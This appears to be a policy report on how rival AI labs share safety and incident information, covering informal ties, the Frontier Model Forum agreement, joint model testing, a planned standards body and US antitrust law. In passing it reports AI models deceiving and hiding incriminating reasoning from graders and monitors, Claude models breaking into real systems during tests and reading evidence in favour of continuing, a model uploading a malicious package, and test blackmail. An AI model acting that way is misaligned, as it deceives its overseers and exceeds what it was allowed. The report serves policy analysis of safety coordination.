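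Joint papers may also shorten later explanations by giving the labs a common vocabulary. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), which builds on the 2025 paper, distinguishes three ways in which monitoring can fail. The reasoning may leave out the relevant information, it may include the information in a form that nobody can easily understand, or it may state the information clearly and the monitor may still reach the wrong conclusion. An engineer who tells a rival which of these happened conveys a useful part of the diagnosis in one message, even if the two have never met.

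### Training programmes and social circles

Granovetter expected professional meetings and job moves to build weak ties in small technical specialties. The most direct testimony that something similar happens in AI safety comes from *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. An anonymous former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the author that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". The author infers that this may help labs in the same area to share research unofficially. The former employee spoke from first-hand experience, but about research rather than incidents.

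The essay's author, a trainee, also asked two senior Anthropic researchers and former OpenAI staff about publication, and learned roughly how each company decided what to publish. The answers were general and put nobody at much risk, as one would expect from weak ties. A lab employee could plausibly hear about an alert, a supplier's name or the right person to ask in the same way. Some of these circles also include close friends who might say more, but their number is unknown because there seems to be no survey like Schrader's for AI researchers.

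### Public forums

Labs and outside researchers publish a lot of safety work in blog posts and on discussion sites, without waiting for a formal paper. OpenAI describes the posts on its alignment research blog as informal updates. Staff at the labs also read what their rivals publish. For example, in a post about models that recognise when someone is testing them, OpenAI researchers cited Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model.

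In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each publicly disclosed that they had accidentally let graders see models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. A grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can see the chain of thought, the model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of it. Anthropic reported that it had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to graders when training its Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research criticised the company's processes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. OpenAI then announced, in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, that a new automated system had found the same mistake in the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It is not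 known whether Anthropic's admission prompted OpenAI to look.

A post can give everyone an alert, a supplier's name, the outline of a fix and much of a diagnosis at once. It is not a tie, because its author and readers don't need lasting contact. A post is less effective for sharing the skill of detection, since a rival that read OpenAI's notice would still have to build its own software to find the fault.

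### Evaluators and contractors

A broker passes information between parties that have little direct contact. Evaluators are well placed to be brokers because they may work closely with several labs. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues. Six of its eight authors worked at the evaluator Apollo Research. Co-writing a technical paper usually requires a high-bandwidth tie, at least for a few months.

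The clearest example of such an exchange concerns the training fault. OpenAI showed Redwood Research an early draft of its notice and discussed it with them in detail. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the draft lacked information the reviewer needed to judge its main claims. OpenAI's staff then added answers to the most important questions. The reviewer concluded that the company's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the fault had raised about deploying the models. Because Redwood published the review, rival labs could benefit from a private technical discussion they had not taken part in.

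OpenAI refused to disclose the size of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training run, even through a high-bandwidth tie, because the figure was commercially sensitive. The size mattered because the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the model's training attempts, and 1.5% of an enormous run could still be more than most experiments on this problem have covered. OpenAI did describe its own experiments, all but one of which had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood Research found these convincing for the habits they tested, but thought that a rarer habit, such as occasionally mentioning a dangerous goal, might respond differently to training.

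Redwood knew that Anthropic had made the same mistake, and it invited other AI companies to send it similar documents. An evaluator in this position is a bridge if its clients have no other contact, and it could carry a diagnosis or a test case between them. But the exchange with OpenAI only shows information going from a lab to Redwood, not Redwood privately passing one lab's information to another. An evaluator that did so without permission would soon lose its clients.

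Contractors can be even better placed to notice faults that several labs share. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026, in *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, that the testing firm Irregular had worked for both Meta and Anthropic. Such a firm could notice a shared fault before any of its clients and send them all the indicators and the fix. But it has more reason than an evaluator to stay quiet, since the fault may be its own.

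### Joint letters

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 verified signatures. In an earlier, smaller example from February 2026, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed a letter calling for limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

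Two people can sign the same letter without ever speaking, so a signature isn't evidence of a tie. On the day of publication, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories in a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list, 267 of them anonymous. The other 867 names are still useful for what Hansen calls search. An engineer could use them to look for someone at a rival lab who worries about losing control of AI systems. An introduction might then lead to an alert, but the letter itself contained none of the six kinds of incident information.

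Letters may have more influence on decisions that people hesitate to take alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the letter because it helps establish "common knowledge" that labs may need ways to coordinate. Knowledge is common when everyone has it and knows that the others have it too. A manager considering whether to halt dangerous tests may find it easier to do so after seeing senior people at three rivals endorse the option of slowing down. The letter provides the several sources that Centola and Macy say a complex contagion needs. Applying this to tests is speculative, because the signatories did not ask any company to stop anything.

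### Do labs withhold safety research?

How much informal contact matters depends partly on how much the labs publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls it "safety hoarding" when a lab holds back important safety research for commercial reasons. A lab might want to be known as the only safe one, or to have a head start if regulation tightens. It might not want to publish a safety method it considers too expensive to use, since critics would ask why it doesn't use it. Managers may also dislike drawing attention to a problem they haven't solved. The essay cites the self-driving car companies that keep their crash data private as a precedent.

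Its evidence about AI labs is anecdotal and mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. But Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said that most of its research on such risks was published, though he added that his experience might not be typical. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. The two Anthropic researchers said that staff were largely free to publish, though not everything was published.

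Labs almost certainly keep some safety research internal. The reasons are much less certain, but most of it is probably withheld for harmless reasons rather than to keep rivals unsafe. Writing a good paper takes time that a busy team may prefer to spend on the next model. Small engineering improvements may not seem worth a paper. Some findings would help attackers get around a model's safeguards or help competitors build more capable models, and early results can cause false alarms.

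Labs arguably also have a commercial reason to share safety work. When one lab's model cannot do a task, a competitor can demonstrate that its own model can, and the customer switches. But if a model blackmails a customer, the competitor will struggle to prove that its own model is safer, because such failures are rare. The customer may then give up on AI altogether, so a lab protects its own sales by helping rivals prevent such failures. By the same reasoning, each lab will spend too little on safety, since competitors receive part of the benefit.

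The argument works less well for safety features that customers can easily compare. Customers can see when one model refuses a harmless request that another answers, just as they can see other differences in quality. The public may also blame only the lab that discloses a problem. One commenter on the essay thought the press had punished Anthropic for publishing tests in which Claude blackmailed people, when other companies published no such research. After the test incidents of summer 2026, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported calls for new regulation of the industry and a senator's letter to both OpenAI and Anthropic, but also a warning from 15 state attorneys general to OpenAI alone.

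Both arguments can be right about different material. A lab gains little by concealing that a public software package is dangerous, but it may gain a good deal by keeping secret a training method that makes its model both safer and more useful. The anecdotes cannot show whether labs make this distinction, because they concern research papers, and employees may tell friends about work that never becomes a paper.

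### Where informal contact falls short

A conversation between friends usually leaves no record, which makes errors in it difficult to correct. When Anthropic revised its July diagnosis in September 2026, anyone who had relied on its public account could read the new one. If an employee had explained the July version to a few acquaintances at a conference, somebody would have had to remember who they were to send them the correction. Without a record, the receiving lab also cannot easily check whether a warning reached the team that needed it.

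Stories also change as people repeat them, even when the original is public. In the comments on *On closed-door AI safety research*, one reader believed that Anthropic had presented Claude's readiness to report users to the authorities as a desired feature. Another corrected this by quoting Anthropic's document, which described such behaviour as reaching "concerning extremes". An engineer who hears a rumour about a rival's unpublished incident has no public document to check it against.

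Informal contact can depend heavily on a few people. Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who helped write the 2025 paper on monitoring, later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports*, 2026), and nobody has publicly identified the organisation. The three denied wrongdoing.

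The alleged recipient was not a rival lab, so the case is not evidence of contact between competitors, but it may still affect such contact. In an open letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a breach of trust, not for raising safety concerns. The three have an obvious interest in their account, but employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may well avoid outside conversations that the company would have allowed.

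Finally, informal contact misses labs whose staff do not belong to the same circles. None of the monitoring paper's 41 authors listed a Chinese lab as their employer, and Le360 named no Chinese company among the employers of the letter's signatories in July 2026. *On closed-door AI safety research* says informally shared research is unlikely to reach labs in China. The letter is weak evidence because employees in China had little reason to petition the US government. The author list is somewhat better evidence because the paper's subject concerned every developer of reasoning models.

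OpenAI's public posts can alert Chinese engineers to an incident or give them a written diagnosis, but these engineers are less likely than others to have a former colleague at OpenAI who could explain what a post left out. The same lack of personal contacts probably keeps American and British labs from hearing about incidents in China unless a Chinese lab publishes them. Small developers elsewhere may also lack these contacts if they have never hired from a leading lab or worked with its evaluators.

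## Formal channels between AI labs

A formal channel gives employees permission to talk to a competitor and can keep a record of what they said. It also lets people who have never worked together exchange information. The main formal channel between rival labs is an agreement among the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, and by September 2026 both were planning a standards body with Google.

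### The FMF agreement

The members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all of them signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year helping to define the agreement's scope and set up legal protections. The information they share must relate to one of three categories.

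| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), planting harmful examples in training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, indicators such as server addresses |
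| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Developing biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, model autonomy |

The agreement also restricts how members may use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. Members may use the information to detect threats, improve safeguards, evaluate models, look for weaknesses in their own systems, build monitors, plan for incidents, write internal safety policies and do safety research. They may also use it in training, for example to generate synthetic data that corrects a known safety gap.

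In von Hippel's terms, these limits reduce ΔR, the extra profit a firm makes when its partner lacks a piece of know-how. A lab that shares a jailbreak has less reason to fear that a rival will use it to build a more capable model. But the limits can't remove the loss entirely, because a model that resists jailbreaks is easier to sell to cautious customers, and the agreement allows rivals to make that improvement. A lab would also struggle to tell whether a rival had broken the rules during training.

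The FMF deliberately kept its scope narrow. It argues that a well-defined set of risks lets it bring together the teams building defences against those risks, and that they will keep taking part if they get information they can act on. With a vague mandate, members might receive a lot of material without context, and an important warning might reach nobody because no one was responsible for receiving it. The recruiting firm's data give some support to the worry about too much material, since beyond a certain point more information was associated with lower revenue. But the FMF had to choose its categories in advance, so they are most likely to leave out the kinds of failure that nobody expected.

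### What members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 progress update that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a student or someone planning an attack could ask how a virus infects cells.

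The FMF has not published how many items its members shared, how soon after discovery they shared them, how often a firm refused, or how much any model improved as a result. One company could have supplied nearly all the jailbreaks while the others only read them. The FMF's claim that sharing led to concrete safety improvements is believable, because testing one's own model with jailbreaks shared by a rival is an easy way to find weaknesses. But the FMF depends on industry support, and without figures outsiders cannot judge how large the improvements were.

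In June 2026, the latest item on the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page was the May brief, which gave no figures either. Also in June, FMF executive director Chris Meserole told a US House subcommittee that channels for frontier AI risks should focus on meaningful information instead of volume (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). This is a sensible aim, and it means a low message count would not prove the channel was failing. The number of warnings that led another member to fix something would be a better measure.

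Meserole also described adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, at industrial scale and against the provider's terms. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a document on the problem in February 2026.

Distillation seems unusually easy for rival labs to share information about. The same customer may be copying several labs' models, so a suspicious pattern of accounts at one lab could help another identify that customer. Every lab also loses if an outside competitor copies its model cheaply, which makes ΔR small or even negative. Yet Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Labs may therefore be withholding some information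 because they are unsure what the law allows, even where their interests coincide.

### Files, teams and a broker

A collection of jailbreaks is codified knowledge, because an engineer can test every prompt in it on a new model without ever meeting the person who found them. The collection contains the results of weeks of probing, but it conveys little of the finder's skill in inventing attacks. It also may not explain why an attack works, or how many harmless requests a filter would block to stop it. The FMF's guidance on dual-use prompts may convey some of this judgement, because writing it requires deciding what a model should answer in borderline cases.

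The agreement can also create ties between people. Before the members signed it, the FMF had already put researchers in touch with their counterparts at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and when OpenAI published its reports on malicious users. These introductions solve Hansen's search problem, since each researcher learns who at the other company works on the same risk. They can also solve the transfer problem if the teams form a high-bandwidth tie, for example by meeting every week to examine failed attacks together, but teams that only upload files to a shared store may hardly have a tie at all. The FMF hasn't published how often the teams talk.

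A single agreement among six companies replaces up to 15 pairwise ones, and among ten companies it would replace up to 45. The FMF can act as a broker for all the companies. A lab whose staff have few former colleagues at rival labs probably gains the most. OpenAI and Anthropic staff, by contrast, have many other ways to hear from each other.

The agreement may also partly replace personal trust. An engineer who knows that a subject is covered, and that the recipient may use the information only for safety, can rely less on a particular friend's discretion. If Haythornthwaite is right, such a channel would help acquaintances more than friends. The channel doesn't help companies outside the FMF. In February 2026 the FMF intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this.

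### Incidents that fall outside the categories

The three categories depend on what caused a problem, so the agreement can cover a kind of information after one incident but not after another. The table compares an outsider's jailbreak with a lab's own training error, such as letting graders see a model's chain of thought. The table is based on an interpretation of the FMF's published descriptions, and the members' lawyers may read the agreement differently.

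| Information | After an outsider's jailbreak | After the lab's own training error |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Covered | Unclear |
| Indicators and test cases | Covered | Covered if they reveal a capability of concern |
| Name of a shared tool or supplier | Covered if the tool has the flaw | Unclear |
| Diagnosis | Covered where it explains the flaw | Unclear |
| Fix and its drawbacks | Fix covered, cost and delay doubtful | Doubtful |
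| Skill of detection | Partly covered, through safety protocols | Doubtful |

The FMF agreement may not cover training errors that produce misaligned behaviour. Such an error compromises a model's safety, so it could count as a vulnerability on a broad reading, but the FMF's examples of vulnerabilities all involve somebody trying to defeat a safeguard. There was no attacker when Anthropic and OpenAI exposed chains of thought to their graders. The permitted uses include planning for incidents and improving monitors, but they do not settle the question because they govern only what a recipient may do with information the agreement already covers.

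When Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during Anthropic's tests, they displayed offensive hacking and autonomy. Both are capabilities of concern, so Anthropic could presumably tell other members what the models had managed to do. But the misunderstanding with Irregular that left the connection open is not a capability. The models' habit of interpreting evidence in favour of continuing is not strictly a capability either, although it was the most useful part of the later diagnosis.

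Unclear wording matters because an engineer who isn't sure whether the agreement covers a training error may avoid the subject, as Bouty's researchers did when they were unsure. A lab can still publish the error, as both companies did, but it must leave out anything too sensitive for the public. Adding a fourth category for failures in a lab's own training and testing would fix much of this, but would give up some of the narrowness that the FMF values.

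### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards on their own models that would have interfered with the tests. They published their results at the same time in August.

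| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions when a user contradicts them | Slightly better than o3, and well ahead of OpenAI's other models |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts | Refused to answer up to 70% of the time, with low accuracy when they did answer |
| Avoiding scheming, such as lying or cheating to reach a goal | Sonnet 4 among the two best models, Opus 4 weaker |

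For the last test, OpenAI ran each of 13 artificial scenarios 100 times. In one, a model could get access to a restricted tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then faced a situation where using it would bring a much better result. OpenAI had developed most of the scenarios to expose failures in its own smaller reasoning models, and it warned against direct comparisons between the companies.

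Some results needed explaining, which is a good argument for high-bandwidth ties. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader, so anyone who received only the raw scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion. OpenAI also found that o3's written reasoning typically stated a planned lie explicitly, whereas Opus 4's often avoided words associated with deception even when the model went on to deceive. A monitor designed around o3 might therefore miss the same behaviour in Opus 4 unless its designers knew about this difference.

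Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to cooperate with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. The tests also included unusual scenarios, some about whistleblowing, that went beyond what OpenAI normally tested. In Aral and Van Alstyne's terms, the exchange had high bandwidth, but much of what OpenAI received was not new to it. Confirmation from a competitor still has some value, because a competitor has less reason to overlook a fault.

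The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is the clearest public case of a high-bandwidth tie between rival labs, though the two teams may have talked less than that description suggests. Each lab mostly used its own tools with minimal changes, and OpenAI thanked its Anthropic collaborators but didn't disclose how many calls or messages the work took. The exchange was also safer for both companies than a conversation about an incident would be, because any developer could already use the models and both sides knew from the start that they would publish. It shows that two competitors can arrange detailed technical work on safety, but it is much weaker evidence that they would open their internal records to each other after an incident.

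Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a repost of the Techzine article, adds that Anthropic revoked the special access shortly afterwards, following a dispute over its terms of use. A commercial disagreement between two labs may therefore end an exchange that their safety researchers want to continue.

OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and suggested that better shared testing software would make future rounds easier. Neither company appears to have announced a second round by December 2026. A single round has limited value because models change quickly. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published the results, so the o3 findings described a model it had begun to replace. With regular rounds, the two teams would also have had time to learn each other's vocabulary, and each would have known whom to call when an incident occurred.

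### The planned standards body

The labs' contacts in September 2026 were mostly about rules. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, traces the labs' reported plan for a standards body to 14 July, when Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led body for frontier AI. He modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms.

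Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on 12 September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies had been in contact for several weeks. Lehane compared their contacts to airlines helping one another with safety, and saw no need for an antitrust waiver.

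The people involved may well have had frequent, detailed contact during several weeks of talks. But someone negotiating the rules of a standards body is unlikely to know which transcripts misled an investigator. Hansen's point that a contact's knowledge has to be relevant applies here. The negotiators could help an engineer find the right person at another lab and could get permission for them to talk, but probably couldn't explain the fault themselves.

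By 24 September the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

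SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, certify auditors, and set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) gives a fuller account of the plan in Chinese. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run its own tests or how it would divide the work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Membership was also undecided, but the planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. Some in the industry worried that SAFA would become a barrier to smaller competitors, and one person who had worked with the FMF doubted that creating such organisations necessarily solves the problem.

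Its effect on incident information depends on who would receive the reports, which the published accounts don't specify. If only SAFA's own staff received them, other labs would learn no more than the staff chose to pass on. A common format could still help indirectly, because two labs that use the same definition of an incident and the same severity scores can spend their first conversation on the fault instead of on terminology.

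SAFA would also begin by connecting three companies that are already well connected, so it would at first add little reach in Granovetter's sense. It might add bandwidth, or help all three adopt an expensive precaution together. A developer with no other contact at the leading labs would gain more from membership than any of the founding companies would.

The three companies do not appear to have announced SAFA's launch by early December 2026. On 29 September, they joined Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX in signing a voluntary White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed: the companies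 agreed to form a safety monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. None of the listed commitments requires a lab to share information with another lab.

Auditors could still become brokers if several labs hired the same firm, though they would face the same confidentiality problem as evaluators. Legislation might create another kind of broker: *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who worked at two labs could recognise the same fault in both, but would need legal authority to warn the second lab about what they had found at the first.

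### Disclosure through a central coordinator

A central body could also pass on warnings itself. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposed such a system for dangerous abilities in AI models, based loosely on how security researchers disclose software flaws. Anyone who finds evidence of a dangerous ability, such as a lab or an independent researcher, reports it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator privately sends the reports it judges noteworthy to defenders, who may be government agencies, other AI developers or companies that supply computing power. The defenders then have time to respond before the public and any attackers learn of the ability.

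In one hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer discovers before release that its model has a new ability to carry out cyberattacks. Reporting the discovery lets agencies and AI developers use the same ability to strengthen critical infrastructure. Under the FMF agreement, the developer could tell the other members about this capability, but an outside researcher who had found it would have no comparable channel for telling them. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that labs may benefit from sharing more than capabilities, such as a model's propensity to cause extreme harm. This would include more of what labs learn from their own incidents than the FMF's categories clearly do.

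The proposal works well for alerts, since any finder would be only one step from the coordinator and two from every defender, but explanations are harder. If ten labs each sent two reports a month, and each report took 12 exchanges to understand, as in the earlier toy calculation, the coordinator's staff would need 240 exchanges a month to understand the reports before explaining them to anyone. They could avoid much of this work by assessing each report quickly and then introducing the finder to the defender who needs the details.

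Unclear definitions could add to the load. O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies afraid of liability may report too much, citing the CyberTipline, an American system for reporting child sexual abuse material, which has struggled to manage the reports it receives. Companies may also report too little if they fear that the law won't protect a particular disclosure. Underreporting is a more serious risk when the coordinator is in government. The FMF argues in its brief that firms will limit what they share if taking part can trigger a duty to report.

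Meserole recommended strengthening existing channels, arguing that it is faster to build on trusted relationships than to create new institutions. He has an interest in this view because he heads one of those channels, the FMF, but it is compatible with the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues propose. They name the FMF as one of the organisations that could lead work on a common language for reports. They intend the coordinator to guarantee a minimum of sharing and expect more specialised routes to develop alongside it. They also advise developers to build working relationships with other AI companies as part of their preparations.

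## Legal limits on contact between rival labs

Lawyers may object when safety teams at rival labs want to discuss an incident. In the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Trade secret law and employment contracts restrict what an engineer may reveal, and a frank message about an incident can become evidence in a lawsuit.

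### How antitrust law treats talk between competitors

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts mostly judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, so companies can't defend them by pointing to good intentions. For most other agreements, courts apply the *rule of reason* and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

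Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a lab that stops its own tests after reading a rival's public notice does not violate it. If two labs promise each other to stop, however, a court might treat the promise as a restriction on output. Felstead examines four versions of a plan by Alaga and Schuett in which labs would pause development after a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. A truly voluntary pause raises little concern, while a contract to pause carries considerable risk. Using a shared auditor might help the labs argue for the rule of reason, but each lab would still have promised to stop because of a rival's result. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

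Conversations between rival labs can create antitrust risk even if nobody promises anything. Competitors who know each other's plans can more easily avoid competing, and a court may treat their contacts as evidence of a hidden agreement. Under guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in 2000, information about prices, costs, output and strategy was more likely to raise concern than other information, and future plans were more likely to do so than past events. By this standard, safety teams should not discuss what their labs will charge next month, when the next model will come out or what it will be able to do, but they can safely share the file name of a malicious software package.

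Most information about an incident concerns a past technical event, so a narrow exchange would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. Discussing contractors or delays needs more care. One lab can tell another which contractor's test environment failed, but an agreement between them to stop hiring that contractor could look like a boycott. An engineer who explains how long a fix delayed other work may also reveal when the next model is due. These are inferences from general rules, since no court appears to have ruled on an exchange of incident information between AI labs.

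Labs may not be able to rely on safety as an antitrust defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A lab's lawyers would therefore rather show that an information exchange did not harm competition than argue that its safety benefits outweighed the harm.

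### The cybersecurity precedents

In 2014, the Department of Justice and the FTC acknowledged that some companies were similarly reluctant to share information about cyberattacks, especially with competitors, because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing. They reasoned that information about cyber threats is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

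The statement could not remove the risk entirely, because state attorneys general and private parties can also bring antitrust cases. Private parties bring most of them, and a private plaintiff who wins can generally recover three times the loss. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private organisations exchange certain threat information, or help one another, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. According to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 Just Security article by two supporters of a similar law for AI, the 2015 act may have changed little about what was legal, but it made the law far clearer.

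The act may already cover some exchanges between AI labs. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in this view but recommends an explicit exemption because the coverage is uncertain. The malicious package that a Claude model uploaded to PyPI is close to what Congress had in mind in 2015. Anthropic's later finding that its models had read evidence selectively is much further away, because it describes the models' habits rather than an attack on a computer system. The act therefore protects indicators, which are easy to send anyway, much more clearly than it protects a diagnosis.

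The act also needs periodic renewal. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that negotiators had left renewal out of the previous annual defence bill. At the time, a temporary extension was due to end on 30 January 2026. In June 2026, Roll Call reported that a long-term renewal was still held up, partly by political objections. A lab that relies on the act for a lasting exchange with a rival may therefore lose the act's protection.

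### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that would create an exemption written for AI. It would let companies exchange information or assistance about six kinds of risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first gave the Department of Justice written notice. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the bill.

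| Covered risk | An exchange it might protect |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | Account patterns that suggest a foreign lab is copying a model |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons | A test case based on a model's break-in |
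| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health | A warning about an agent that interfered with a power grid |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down | A diagnosis of how a model got out of its test environment |
| AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | Signs that an automated research system had avoided review |
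| AI is open to unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries | The name of a compromised tool used in training |

The fourth category matters most for the incidents of 2026. The bill defines a risk as a potential for harm and expressly includes training and testing, so a near miss could qualify. Mistakenly letting graders see a model's chain of thought could also qualify if it substantially weakened monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is less clear about such errors. The bill would not cover every failure labs might want to discuss, however. For example, a chatbot that gave patients bad medical advice would probably fall outside all six categories.

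To qualify for the protection, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of what it did had another purpose. A company receiving information would also have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. The exemption would not cover exchanges of price or cost information. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an exchange that was likely to increase the risks overall, even if the companies had meant well.

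These conditions suit some contacts better than others. If an engineer explains a monitoring failure and expects help with an unrelated training problem in return, as in von Hippel's know-how trading, the exchange may no longer be exclusively for security. The ban on cost information could also complicate a discussion between two labs about whether a monitor is worth its running costs. And because the companies bear the burden of proof, a scheduled call with an agenda and notes would be easier to defend than a conversation at a party.

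Much of the sponsors' case concerned foreign copying of American models. The release from Senator Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), lists Google among the endorsers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. According to the release, the bill would cover sharing through the Frontier Model Forum and other industry groups. The U.S. House's companion bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), went to the Judiciary Committee.

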